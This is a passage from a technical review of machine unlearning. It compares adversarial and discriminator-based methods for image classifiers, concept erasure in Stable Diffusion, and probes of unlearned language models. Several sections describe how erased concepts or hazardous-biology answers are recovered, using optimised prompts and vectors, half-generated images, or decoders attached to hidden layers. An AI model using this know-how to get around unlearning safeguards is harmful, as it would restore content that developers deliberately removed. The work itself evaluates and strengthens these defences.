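To test the result, Chen and colleagues trained a "shadow" model of the same design on separate data. They knew which images it had trained on, so they could train an attack to tell its predictions for those images from its predictions for others. They then applied the attack to the unlearned model. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the attack identified 83% of the forget set as training data before unlearning and 18% afterwards, the same as after retraining. After unlearning, it also wrongly identified about 19% of the unseen images as training data, so it no longer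 separated the two sets.

In separate timing experiments on parts of CIFAR-10, the method was 3.3 times as fast as retraining for a small network with 5,000 training images and 22.6 times as fast for a larger network with 25,000.

The classifiers were unusually easy to attack. Chen and colleagues overfitted them on purpose, since the attack relies on overfitting. The CIFAR-100 model had 98% accuracy on its training images and only 31.9% on test images. With a gap that large, an attacker who knows the correct labels hardly needs the model's confidence scores. If the unlearned model still classified 98% of the forget set correctly, guessing "forgotten" whenever a prediction was correct would be right about 83% of the time. Chen and colleagues measured test accuracy, running time and the success of their own attack, none of which would show whether this simpler guess works.

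The experiments also included less overfitted models, trained on a data set of shopping records with two classes. The distribution of the model's outputs for the forget set shifted until it almost matched the distribution for unseen records. On a version of the data set with 20 classes, raising α from 0.6 to 0.8 meant that the attack classified 64% of the forget set as unseen data, up from 61%, but test accuracy fell from 71% to 64%.

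Another weakness of using a shadow model is that the attack was trained to recognize how an ordinary model treats its training data, and was never retrained on the unlearned model's outputs. If unlearning leaves a different kind of trace, the attack wasn't trained to detect it. A new classifier trained on the unlearned model's predictions would be a harder test, as it was for the encoders in the previous section.

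### A discriminator that knows the labels

Sharma, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Adversarial Unlearning*, gave their discriminator more information. For each image, it receives:

- the model's unsorted prediction;
- the average change in that prediction when random noise is added to the image, measured over ten noisy copies;
- the correct label.

The discriminator A is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. With v for these three inputs together and M for the classifier, the game is

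min over M, max over A: E_retain[ℓ(M(x), y)] + α E[log A(v_forget) + log(1 − A(v_unseen))]

The second part is the score V(D) from the original work on adversarial training, applied to forgotten and unseen images. Sharma and colleagues train A for 1,000 steps before unlearning begins, so it gives useful feedback from the start.

They deleted a random 10% of the training images from classifiers with ordinary test accuracy and compared the results with those from retraining. They then ran a separate attack, trained on the model's confidence for training and test images. All figures except the times are percentages.

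| | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, unlearned | CIFAR-100, retrained | CIFAR-100, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the forget set | 94.20 | 96.54 | 75.25 | 89.50 |
| Accuracy on test images | 94.30 | 93.50 | 74.57 | 71.25 |
| Forget set taken for unseen images | 13.91 | 8.25 | 49.68 | 30.09 |
| Time in minutes | 82 | 8 | 82 | 13 |

The attack classified only 13.91% of the forget set as unseen when the CIFAR-10 model had been retrained without those images. It misclassified the other 86% as training data, because a good classifier is also confident about most new photographs. The raw score is therefore hard to interpret without the retrained model's score for comparison. By that comparison, the method made real progress. Further training on the retain set alone, a common method that takes little compute, scored only 1.70% on CIFAR-10 and 5.66% on CIFAR-100.

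On CIFAR-100, though, the unlearned model was still far from the retrained one. It classified 89.5% of the forget set correctly but only 71.25% of the test images. An attacker who guessed "forgotten" whenever the model classified an image correctly would be right 59% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the retrained model. The discriminator had the labels and could have used the same rule, yet training did not remove the gap in accuracy.

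### Differences before the final layer

Sharma and colleagues noticed that the model tended to fool the discriminator through changes to its own final layer, while its features, the representations just before that layer, still differed between the forget set and unseen images. This is expected when the discriminator receives only outputs, because changing how the final layer maps features to outputs is enough to fool it.

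To spread the change through the network, they added a term borrowed from Barlow Twins, a method for learning representations without labels. It pairs images from the forget set with unseen ones and computes the correlation Cᵢⱼ between feature i of the first image and feature j of the second, across all pairs in a batch. Training then lowers

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + 0.005 Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

so that each feature correlates with itself and not with the others.

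Barlow Twins pairs two distorted versions of the same picture, so it makes sense to want their features to match. Here the paired images are unrelated. If each set is centred on its own mean, as in Barlow Twins, the features of randomly paired images have zero correlation on average, however much the two sets differ. Centring would also remove any difference between the means, which is the difference a linear classifier can use most easily. It is therefore unclear how this term could make the features indistinguishable.

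Its measured effect was small. On CIFAR-10, it raised the share of forget-set images classified as unseen from 7.60% to 8.25%. Sharma and colleagues tried attacks based on several properties of the predictions, but did not test whether a classifier could still distinguish the forget set from unseen images using their features.

In *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (2025), Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues attached the discriminator directly to the features. Their method, SURE, uses Ganin and Lempitsky's gradient-reversal layer, with the forget set and unseen images as the two kinds of input. They then attacked the features with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the images with the closest representations.

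In a test that deleted ten images from one class, SURE came closer to the retrained model than any other method tested, on two versions of this attack. This is better evidence than a result from an attack on outputs, because the nearest-neighbour classifier was new and worked on the layer where differences tend to remain. But ten images are very few to train an attack on, and one of the two versions had to learn from them directly.

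When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues deleted random images from all classes, membership attacks on the outputs gave similar results for every unlearning method and for the retrained model. Passing the test in that setting therefore does little to distinguish one method from another.

### Refitting the discriminator at every step

A discriminator trained alongside a changing model can fail because it lags behind. Di, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, avoid this by using a discriminator simple enough to refit completely at each step. It is a linear support vector machine, a maximum-margin classifier with a penalty for points on the wrong side of the margin. They describe the training as a Stackelberg game, in which the model moves first and the discriminator gives the best possible reply.

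Each round has four steps:

1. Update the model to improve its accuracy on the retain set.
2. Collect its outputs for the forget set and for unseen images, and divide them into two parts.
3. Fit the support vector machine to the first part and measure how well it separates the second.
4. Update the model to make that separation worse.

In the last step, the model has to take account of how the best discriminator would change in response. Write d for the outputs used for fitting and a for the discriminator's weights. There is no formula that gives the best a for every d, but the best a satisfies a set of equations, f(d, a) = 0. If d changes slightly, a must change so that f stays at zero. This gives

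∂a/∂d = −(∂f/∂a)⁻¹ ∂f/∂d

Multiplying this by the effect of the model's weights on d, and by the effect of a on the score, gives the direction in which to change the model. This is called implicit differentiation. Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the size of the discriminator's problem, so the technique would be hard to use with a large neural network as the discriminator.

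Di and colleagues compared their method with that of Sharma and colleagues, among others. They deleted a random 10% of the training images and trained new attacks on the finished models' outputs. These are the percentages for CIFAR-100:

| Model | Accuracy on the forget set | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 69.3 | 70.4 | 51.8 |
| Further training on the retain set | 99.8 | 71.2 | 66.3 |
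| Sharma and colleagues | 80.2 | 66.9 | 57.6 |
| Di and colleagues | 72.4 | 63.8 | 54.1 |

Refitting the discriminator seems to have helped, though the two methods differ in other ways and scored almost the same on CIFAR-10 (51.8% and 52.0%). The model's test accuracy was also 6.6 points lower than with retraining. Its accuracy on the forget set was still 8.6 points higher than on test images, so guessing "forgotten" for every correct prediction would score 54.3%. The trained attack did no better than this rule, so its score probably understates what remained.

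### What it means when an attack fails

Di and colleagues explicitly assume that if an attack cannot distinguish the forget set from unseen images, the influence of the forget set is gone. They defend this partly by arguing that a sophisticated attack ought to find any remaining influence. Their own remarks about easy and hard images point to a problem with this assumption, because a typical photograph of a cat gets a confident, correct prediction whether or not the model trained on it. An attack may fail on that photograph even before unlearning, so its failure afterwards is not evidence that unlearning did anything.

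Another problem is that the test closely resembles the training objective. All three classifiers trained against a discriminator that received their outputs learned to make the forget set look unseen, and the main test then measured whether it looked unseen. A separate attack makes the test less circular, but one that relies on confidence or correctness measures much the same quantity.

A model can also do well on this test after very local changes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Not All Wrong is Bad*, use no discriminator. For each image to be forgotten, they find a nearby adversarial example, an image altered just enough for the model to misclassify it, and train the model further on these altered images. This moves the boundary between classes mainly around the forgotten images and largely preserves the model's other behaviour. After they deleted a random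 10% of CIFAR-10, even the best attacks they tried did no better than guessing. That may be good for privacy, but it would be strange to say the model no longer knows about the things in the photographs.

An attack with an average accuracy near chance may still identify a few of the forgotten images with certainty. Di and colleagues therefore note that auditors can instead measure how many training examples an attack identifies at a very low false positive rate.

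*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses membership inference to estimate a lower bound on ε, the quantity that certified removal limits. Certified methods gave very small lower bounds, while methods without a proof regularly gave bounds in the tens or higher. An ε of 10 means that some outcome is about 22,000 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. The audit does not yet cover the looser definition with an allowance δ for rare events, so unusual outcomes may account for some of these large values. Still, membership inference is better suited to estimating a lower bound than to confirming removal, because a successful attack proves that a trace remains but a failed one proves very little.

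### Removing a whole class

Developers sometimes want a classifier to forget an entire class, such as aeroplanes. This is closer to removing a capability, but it makes the membership test misleading in a new way. In Di and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a retrained model that had never seen the class classified none of its images correctly, and a new attack distinguished those images from ordinary test images with 99.35% accuracy. Training until the discriminator fails would make the model less like the retrained one, as with Grumpy Cat and the discriminator of Wu and colleagues.

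A better test compares the unlearned model directly with retrained models. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) did this for seven methods of class removal in *Erased, but Not Gone*. None of these methods trains against a discriminator, so the results bear on tests of outputs in general and only indirectly on the methods above.

Yong and colleagues trained ten models without the class, each with a different random seed, to see how much retrained models differ among themselves. They compared representations in the layer just before the output, using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

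CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

Each row of X is one model's representation of an image, with the average subtracted, and Y contains the other model's representations of the same images. XXᵀ lists how similar the first model's representations are for each pair of images, and YYᵀ does the same for the second model. CKA measures how well these two lists agree, with 1 for perfect agreement. Rotating all of a model's representations together does not change CKA, which is useful because two networks trained separately rarely use the same coordinates, even when they have learned much the same thing.

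The table gives their main results for CIFAR-10. The CKA column gives the average similarity to the retrained models on images of the forgotten class. The last column shows how accurately a linear probe trained with all the original labels classifies images of that class.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class (%) | Accuracy on other classes (%) | Membership attack (%) | CKA | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
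| Original | 98.65 | 98.35 | 81.1 | 0.580 | 98.20 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 98.74 | 26.3 | 0.800 | 45.14 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 98.98 | 40.2 | 0.517 | 46.02 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.55 | 84.27 | 22.1 | 0.443 | 49.38 |
| UNSIR | 0.00 | 27.55 | 20.1 | 0.017 | 54.18 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00 | 97.87 | 4.2 | 0.087 | 74.68 |
| SSD | 0.00 | 97.39 | 4.9 | 0.603 | 70.24 |
| POUR-P | 0.00 | 98.36 | 10.8 | 0.627 | 83.38 |
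| POUR-D | 0.02 | 96.90 | 11.0 | 0.630 | 70.24 |

Amnesiac and SSD never predict the forgotten class, remain accurate on the others, and mostly defeat the membership attack. But their attack scores are far below the retrained model's 26.3%, which is itself a sign of editing. Their representations also differ from those of retrained models. CKA between pairs of retrained models ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84, and all seven unlearned models fell outside that range. SSD's CKA with the retrained models was 0.603, barely above the original model's 0.580.

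Yong and colleagues also prove that models with identical outputs can have different representations. Suppose the last layer multiplies a representation by a matrix W, and z is a nonzero vector for which Wz = 0. Adding z to the representation of every forgotten image leaves all outputs unchanged, but a linear classifier can detect the shift. The measurements show that large differences also occur in practice.

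CKA can be low because the forgotten class is still there or because unlearning scrambled the representations, as it probably did with UNSIR, which also lost most of its accuracy on the other classes. The probe measures more directly whether the class is still readable, and again the retrained model is the right standard. That model had learned nothing from the class's images, yet the probe could identify 45% of them from its features, well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The probe's accuracy on SCRUB is within one point of that figure, but it is far higher on Amnesiac, SSD and both versions of POUR. SCRUB therefore looks the best of the seven by this measure, although a membership attack did better on its outputs than on those of the other six.

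Yong and colleagues then trained some of the models again on five images of the forgotten class and counted how many passes through the data it took for accuracy on new images of that class to reach 90%. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 passes. SSD needed 25 to 35, and POUR-D needed 15 or 16 in the two of its three runs that succeeded, so both had probably kept something useful. SCRUB took only 4 or 5, but its accuracy on every other class fell to zero, which suggests that it had begun to give the same answer for every image. Amnesiac did not reach 90% in any of its three runs, despite a probe accuracy of 74.68% and a CKA of only 0.087. Information that a probe can read from a model's features therefore does not always help the model relearn quickly.

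## Generation tests on image models with an erased concept

Unlike an image classifier, which can only label pictures, an image generator can draw what it has retained. The most direct way to test an edited generator is to try to make it draw the erased concept.

Most of the experiments below use Stable Diffusion, which turns noise and a prompt into a picture. A text encoder first converts the prompt into vectors. The model then fills a latent, a small grid that represents the picture in compressed form, with random numbers. A denoising network uses the prompt's vectors to estimate the noise in the latent, then removes a little of it. It repeats this step, typically 50 times. The prompt influences each step through cross-attention layers, in which each region of the latent takes in information from the words most relevant to it. Finally, a decoder expands the clean latent into a full-size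 picture.

### DoCo: a discriminator on half-finished pictures

Wu and colleagues call their method DoCo, short for "domain correction". It builds on the method of Kumari and colleagues, which reduces the squared difference between the noise predicted for the target, "Grumpy Cat", and the noise predicted for the anchor, "cat". Wu and colleagues object that this depends too much on the wording of the training prompts, so the erasure may not carry over to other prompts. They want to match the distributions of outputs for the target and the anchor instead.

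Training a discriminator on finished pictures would be difficult, because each one results from a long chain of denoising steps. DoCo therefore compares the results of single steps. It takes a picture generated by the original model, adds noise, and has the edited model remove one step's worth of that noise, guided by either the anchor prompt c or the target prompt c∗. The discriminator D, a convolutional network with five layers, receives the resulting latent x and estimates the probability that the prompt was the anchor:

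min over the model, max over D: E[log D(x(c))] + E[log(1 − D(x(c∗)))]

This is the score V(D) from the original work on adversarial training. To keep the model from drawing Grumpy Cat for both prompts, DoCo adds a second loss, the ordinary denoising error on the anchor. Write G_u for the gradient of the unlearning objective and G_r for the gradient of this retaining loss. When the two do not conflict, the model follows G_u. When G_u · G_r is negative, it follows

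G = G_u − (G_u · G_r / ‖G_r‖²) G_r

For a model with two weights, suppose G_u is (1, −1) and G_r is (0, 1). Following G_u would raise the retaining loss by changing the second weight. The formula gives (1, 0), which changes only the first weight, so a very small step in that direction leaves the retaining loss unchanged. The formula uses G_r only to block harmful changes, never to repair damage, so small errors from finite steps could still accumulate.

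Training takes 2,000 steps with batches of eight. The first 1,000 update only the discriminator, which gives it a head start.

### DoCo's results

Wu and colleagues tested each erased concept with 80 prompt templates and ten pictures per template. They scored the pictures with CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a text. The table gives CLIP's accuracy, in percent, at recognising each concept. Lower is better for the erased concept and higher for the others. ESD trains the model to treat the erased concept like an empty prompt, and SPM adds a small adapter to the network.

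| Model | Snoopy (erased) | Mickey | SpongeBob | Van Gogh (erased) | Picasso | Rembrandt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.0 | 93.3 | 90.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ESD | 38.6 | 31.7 | 39.2 | 33.6 | 88.7 | 79.0 |
| Kumari and colleagues | 74.9 | 83.4 | 86.4 | 41.3 | 97.3 | 96.5 |
| SPM | 40.3 | 92.1 | 81.0 | 42.2 | 100 | 97.9 |
| DoCo | 35.8 | 89.2 | 87.2 | 31.1 | 100 | 98.1 |

DoCo has the best balance of the four, and its treatment of conflicting gradients accounts for much of this. When the researchers simply added a retaining loss instead, CLIP still recognised Snoopy 60.3% of the time. But after DoCo erased three cartoon characters together, CLIP still recognised SpongeBob 31.7% of the time, against 12.3% with ESD. For celebrities, the researchers measured the distance between generated and real faces. Erasing Cristiano Ronaldo with DoCo raised this distance from 0.75 to 0.89,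 the same as with SPM.

An accuracy of 35.8% for an erased character is hard to interpret, since CLIP might label a different cartoon dog "Snoopy" if its other options fit worse. The scores also measure how far the images are from the target, while the training objective was for them to match the anchor. Wu and colleagues did not train a fresh classifier to check whether they did.

DoCo affects some prompts outside its training set. Erasing "Van Gogh" stopped the prompt "Starry Night" from producing his painting, and erasing "Dog" stopped "Husky" from producing a husky. The other methods in the comparison failed on these prompts. This is evidence against the narrowest kind of suppression, in which a model reacts only to the exact words used in training. But the evidence consists of a few example pictures without a success rate, and both prompts are closely related to the erased words.

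Wu and colleagues say they aim to completely eliminate the target concept "in a distributional sense". The distributions are those of the model's outputs for the target and anchor prompts. Making them equal does not establish what the model would draw for an input outside those two sets.

The goal is not stricter than that of the older method either. Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence*, show that both losses are special cases of one problem, which is to reduce some measure of divergence between the model's next-step distributions for target and anchor. Each step draws from a normal distribution around a predicted mean, with a fixed variance σ². For two such distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much distributions differ, is

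KL = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / 2σ²

The squared difference is zero exactly when the means agree, so reducing it already aims at identical distributions. The choice of divergence affects the course of training and may well affect how the erasure generalises, but it doesn't change the best possible solution. Novello and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that a version with a discriminator converges if it starts close enough to the solution. Training that starts further away could still circle, as described earlier.

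### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues tested whether edits that erase a concept from an image model destroy the concept or only steer the model away from it. If an edit only redirects the prompt's guidance, an unusual input may bring the concept back. If the edit destroys the concept, no input should bring it back, and the model generates something similar instead because the prompt still guides it toward the concept.

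They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods to remove ten kinds of object, such as churches and garbage trucks, and three painters' styles. Besides ESD, in two versions, the methods were:

- UCE, which uses a formula to change the cross-attention weights so that the target no longer has its usual effect.
- RECE, which repeats such an edit against inputs that would regenerate the concept.
- Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on pictures of the concept.
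- Task vectors, which train a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily and then move the original weights in the opposite direction.
- STEREO, which searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them.

Some tests search for an input that makes the edited model draw the concept, by optimising either the prompt's text or a vector that serves as a new word. Others supply visual context by having the edited model fill a hole in a picture of the concept or finish a picture that the original model began. Another test adds extra noise during generation so that the model explores more possible pictures.

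The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the concept. For the half-made pictures, the original model had completed 10 of 50 steps. The last column instead gives the accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised vector | Optimised text | Half-made picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
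| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, every method appears to erase the concept. An optimised vector brings it back in 71.2% of UCE's pictures but only 0.6% of those from gradient ascent. RECE resists optimised text almost as well as gradient ascent does, but it is nearly as vulnerable as UCE to an optimised vector. STEREO resists both, yet it completes the concept in 21.2% of pictures partly generated by the original model. The figure was 3.2% when the original model had run only five steps. A good result on one test therefore does not predict the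 result on another, even for a method designed to withstand attack.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that, compared with ordinary prompts, optimised prompts raised the rate at which the erased concept returned from 18.5% to 36.9% for UCE and from 26.5% to 66.7% for ESD. The rate stayed at about 15% for Receler, a method trained against such prompts.

The methods that resisted these tests better also did more damage to unrelated concepts. Accuracy on those concepts was 75.0% with UCE but only 52.2% with gradient ascent and 52.8% with STEREO. General damage may explain some of gradient ascent's success, since a model that draws everything worse will also draw the erased concept worse when someone tries to recover it. It cannot explain all of it, because the model still drew about half of the unrelated concepts correctly, while the erased one almost never returned.

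*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that some such damage is unavoidable. Its theorem assumes that robust erasure must change the model's internal activations for the target concept by a minimum amount. Whichever method is used, this change also affects other concepts that share those activations. The theorem implies a conflict only to the extent that concepts overlap, so it does not show that every robust method must do as much damage as gradient ascent.

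### How strong the tests are

Lu and colleagues did not test a model trained without the concept, which makes a successful recovery harder to interpret. Researchers originally developed vector optimisation to teach image models new things, such as the look of a particular toy, from a few pictures, and Lu and colleagues used 100 for each concept. A model that had never seen a garbage truck might also draw something like one after this optimisation. The 71.2% for UCE is good evidence that the edit is easy to get around, but part of that figure may reflect what the optimisation added.

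The test that fills a hole in a picture has a similar problem. The hole covered about a fifth of each picture, but the classifier judged the whole picture, most of which already showed the concept. It recognised the concept in 77.7% of the original model's completions and in 61.7% after gradient ascent. A separate CLIP score for the filled area alone is more informative. It fell from 29.5 to 26.9 with UCE, 24.8 with gradient ascent and 22.7 with STEREO. The model edited with task vectors filled in recognisable parts of *The Starry Night*, although it had resisted the optimised vector.

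The noise test supplies no pictures of the concept and optimises nothing, so whatever it recovers must come from the model and the prompt. It sometimes succeeded where the searches had failed, for example with a church. But it generates 24 pictures for each prompt and keeps the one that CLIP rates closest to the target, so it does not show how often a single attempt would recover the concept.

Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that noise gives the concept a positive probability of returning, assuming the model has kept some trace of it. A positive probability alone would mean little, because normally distributed noise gives almost any picture a tiny chance of appearing, even in a model that never saw the concept. "Destroyed" can therefore only mean that the concept has become very unlikely, and this requires a threshold for how unlikely it must be.

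Lu and colleagues also examined what replaced each concept as they strengthened the edit. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to converge on one replacement, while ESD produced varied images. They treat a consistent replacement as a sign of destruction but concede that avoidance can produce one too. DoCo would be an example of this kind of avoidance if it worked as intended, since it is designed to replace every Grumpy Cat with an ordinary cat.

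### Which category DoCo belongs in

Lu and colleagues did not test DoCo. It is also missing from a much larger comparison in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), which covers 15 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 11 on version 3. No published test of DoCo appears to use optimised inputs or partly generated images.

The closest substitute is *Discriminator-Guided Unlearning*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, which uses a different kind of generator, a generative adversarial network that draws a requested class, such as a handwritten 3. They first trained a discriminator to treat most real pictures of the forgotten class as fake. They then used it to train the generator to make pictures of that class look fake while keeping the other classes realistic. This is almost the reverse of DoCo, because it makes forbidden outputs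 easier to tell from benign ones.

After training, the generator produced noise for the forgotten class. An attempt to reconstruct the digit from the model produced an unrecognisable shape, as it did with a retrained model. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a membership inference attack on the forgotten class was 68.0% accurate, compared with 72.9% for the retrained model.

Lee and colleagues also measured the distance between generated and real pictures of the forgotten class, treating a larger distance as better forgetting. For cats in CIFAR-10, the distance was 123 for the original model, 126 for the retrained one and 421 for the unlearned one. For the digit 3, the retrained model was closer to the real pictures (40) than the original model, which had trained on them (64). The measure evidently does not track whether a model has learned the class. The noise also distinguishes the unlearned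 model from the retrained one, which reveals the edit. These tests do not settle how DoCo would perform, because it uses a different generator and training objective.

DoCo's objective suggests that the network learns to avoid the erased concept but can still draw it. Suppose the denoising network learned only to treat the vectors for "Grumpy Cat" exactly like those for "cat". Its outputs for the two prompts would have the same distribution, so no discriminator could tell them apart, and "cat" would still work perfectly. This edit would fully satisfy the objective, which doesn't reward removing anything more, but the network could still draw Grumpy Cat from any other vector that led there. UCE and ESD, which also make the target behave like a different prompt, likewise had good results with ordinary prompts and poor ones with optimised vectors.

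This is only an inference, and the "Starry Night" result suggests that DoCo changes more than the minimum. Training might also damage the model's ability to draw the concept, even though the objective does not require it. Much depends on the training pictures, which Wu and colleagues describe inconsistently. According to their text, training starts from pictures of the anchor, in which case the model gets no practice at turning a half-made Grumpy Cat into something else. According to their formula, half of the training pictures show the target. That could make DoCo more resistant to the test with half-made pictures, but a lightly noised Grumpy Cat is still Grumpy Cat after one denoising step, so a good discriminator could always recognise some of these pictures.

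Like DoCo, STEREO and Receler use adversarial training, but their adversaries search for inputs that bring the erased concept back. DoCo's adversary only compares outputs for prompts the developer chose. A method could use both kinds of adversary.

*Unlearn in Context* (2026) tries another way to get beyond fixed prompts, by erasing a concept in many contexts instead of under a single keyword. The paper hypothesises that this destroys the concept. Its tests include prompts that describe the video-game character Mario without naming him, which a filter on the name alone would miss.

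### Choosing the anchor

The anchor determines what a discriminator's failure means. If the target is "garbage truck" and the anchor is "waste collection vehicle", the discriminator will perform close to chance even before unlearning, when nothing has been removed from the model. Its failure therefore shows at most that outputs for the target contain no more of the forbidden concept than outputs for the anchor.

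Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared anchors without using a discriminator. They used 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles, and generated 500 pictures of each after every edit. Synonyms did the least damage to other concepts but erased the target least effectively. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as an empty prompt. Closely related concepts worked best, such as the Clumber spaniel as a replacement for the English springer, another spaniel.

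Erasing a concept mostly damaged related concepts. Erasing the English springer made the model worse at drawing similar dogs but had little effect on vehicles. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells), which the original model drew correctly only about 60% of the time. The model got worse at drawing these whichever concept the researchers erased. Bui and colleagues therefore choose the anchor automatically during training, looking for a concept, or a mixture of several, that differs from the target but is strongly affected by its removal.

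Wen, Zeng and Ding (2026) argue in *AutoAnchor* that a concept close in meaning to the target may still be a poor anchor. They picture realistic images as a thin surface within the much larger space of possible latents, and want the edit to move along that surface. They prove that an edit with an unsuitable anchor points almost entirely away from it. This result depends mainly on the assumption that such an edit behaves like a random direction. If the surface has 100 dimensions in a space of 10,000, only about 1% of a random direction's squared length lies along it. Experiments would have to show whether real edits behave this way. In their own experiments, they adjusted the anchor until it directed the model's attention to the same parts of the picture as the target did. Adding this to existing methods improved CLIP scores for both removal and retention by about 6% on average.

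There is still no agreement on the best anchor. Novello and colleagues cite evidence that concepts replaced by close relatives return more easily after further training. Distant anchors make the concept less likely to return but produce pictures unrelated to the prompt. The anchor that best preserves the model's other abilities may therefore also leave the most of the target concept in the model.

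### Defining erasure without an anchor

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, avoid the choice by first defining the distribution of pictures that the edited model should produce. Let p(x | y) be the original model's probability of drawing picture x for prompt y, and let E(x) measure how strongly x shows the forbidden concept. Among all distributions whose average E is below a chosen limit, they take the one closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Setting the derivative of this constrained problem to zero gives

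p∗(x | y) = p(x | y) e^(−βE(x)) / Z(y)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(y) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that for "a cartoon dog" the original model draws Snoopy 20% of the time, a beagle 50% and a poodle 30%. If the penalty multiplies Snoopy's weight by 0.01 and leaves the other weights unchanged, Snoopy's share falls to about 0.25%. Beagles and poodles make up the rest, still in a ratio of 5 to 3. Using an anchor would instead require choosing which dog replaces Snoopy.

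The formula also shows why a prompt can overcome a fixed penalty. If the original model draws Snoopy 99% of the time for "Snoopy", the same factor of 0.01 still leaves him in about half of the pictures. If an optimised input raised the original share to 99.99%, he would remain in about 99%. A stronger penalty would help, but no finite penalty makes the concept unlikely for every possible input.

In practice, George and colleagues calculate E from CLIP scores, with no penalty below a threshold. When they erased the cartoon character Pikachu using this threshold, the model left him out of 99% of pictures and had an accuracy of 76% on related concepts. Without the threshold, the model never drew him, but its accuracy on related concepts was 8%.

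The table compares TILDE with three other methods. It gives the share of pictures without the erased concept and the accuracy on related concepts, both in percent.

| Method | Objects: forgotten | Objects: related | Characters: forgotten | Characters: related | Styles: forgotten | Styles: related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 62 | 87 | 92 | 57 | 29 | 93 |
| Kumari and colleagues | 61 | 91 | 97 | 59 | 86 | 72 |
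| ESD-x | 77 | 58 | 98 | 23 | 70 | 71 |
| TILDE | 97 | 72 | 99 | 64 | 88 | 76 |

These pictures came from new but ordinary prompts, so we can't tell from the results whether the concept was destroyed or the models only avoid drawing it. George and colleagues also estimated how far the edited models' distributions were from that of a model trained without the forbidden data, using a measure that is zero only if the two distributions are identical. On artistic styles, TILDE came closest with a score of 130, but UCE scored 138 while still drawing the erased style in 71% of pictures, so a model can evidently score well on this measure without forgetting much.

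George and colleagues prove that the model would produce exactly the distribution p∗ if every denoising step satisfied a balance condition. They do not claim that training achieves this, and even a training loss of zero would not guarantee it. The distribution p∗ also does not describe what the weights contain. TILDE keeps the original network frozen and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to correct its output. As with LEACE, anyone who can remove the addition gets the original model back.

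## Language models trained against classifiers of their outputs and hidden states

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. An output matrix W turns the last layer's representation R into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides them by their sum to give probabilities. Most unlearning methods for language models train only these probabilities, so a model could stop giving a forbidden answer while its hidden layers still compute it.

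### Answers recovered from hidden layers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, looked for such answers in the hidden layers of an unlearned model. They froze the model, attached a copy of its output matrix to an earlier layer, and trained the copy to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's representations. They used 80% of the forgotten questions for training and the other 20% for testing. The trained copy is a kind of probe, but it writes out an answer instead of choosing among a few labels.

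They used three benchmarks:

- TOFU has 400 forgotten questions about 20 invented authors.
- MUSE-News has 100 news articles that the model should no longer reproduce, and 100 questions about BBC news.
- WMDP-Bio has questions about hazardous biology, here without the usual multiple-choice options.

The unlearned models came from several methods. GradDiff lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten while training normally on the retain set. NPO does the same but pushes less strongly as an answer becomes less probable, and SimNPO is a variant that corrects for length. NPO with SAM also searches for weights whose behaviour persists when they are changed slightly. RMU instead moves the hidden representations of forbidden text towards a random vector.

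On TOFU, the decoders recovered more from hidden layers than the models' answers contained, for almost every method. On MUSE-News, the NPO and SAM models almost never reproduced the articles, scoring 0.3 and 0 out of 100, but decoders recovered substantial passages from several layers. On the news questions, the decoders did better than the models' answers mainly in the last few layers. On WMDP-Bio, the answers of the GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO models contained almost nothing hazardous, but decoders recovered a good deal of hazardous content. RMU had appeared to remove more than NPO on the multiple-choice version (31.2% accuracy against 42.5%), but decoders recovered much more from the RMU model than from the NPO model.

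The correct answer to one question, about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, is 2005. The NPO, SAM and SimNPO models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders attached to layer 28 of the same models, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, all produced 2005.
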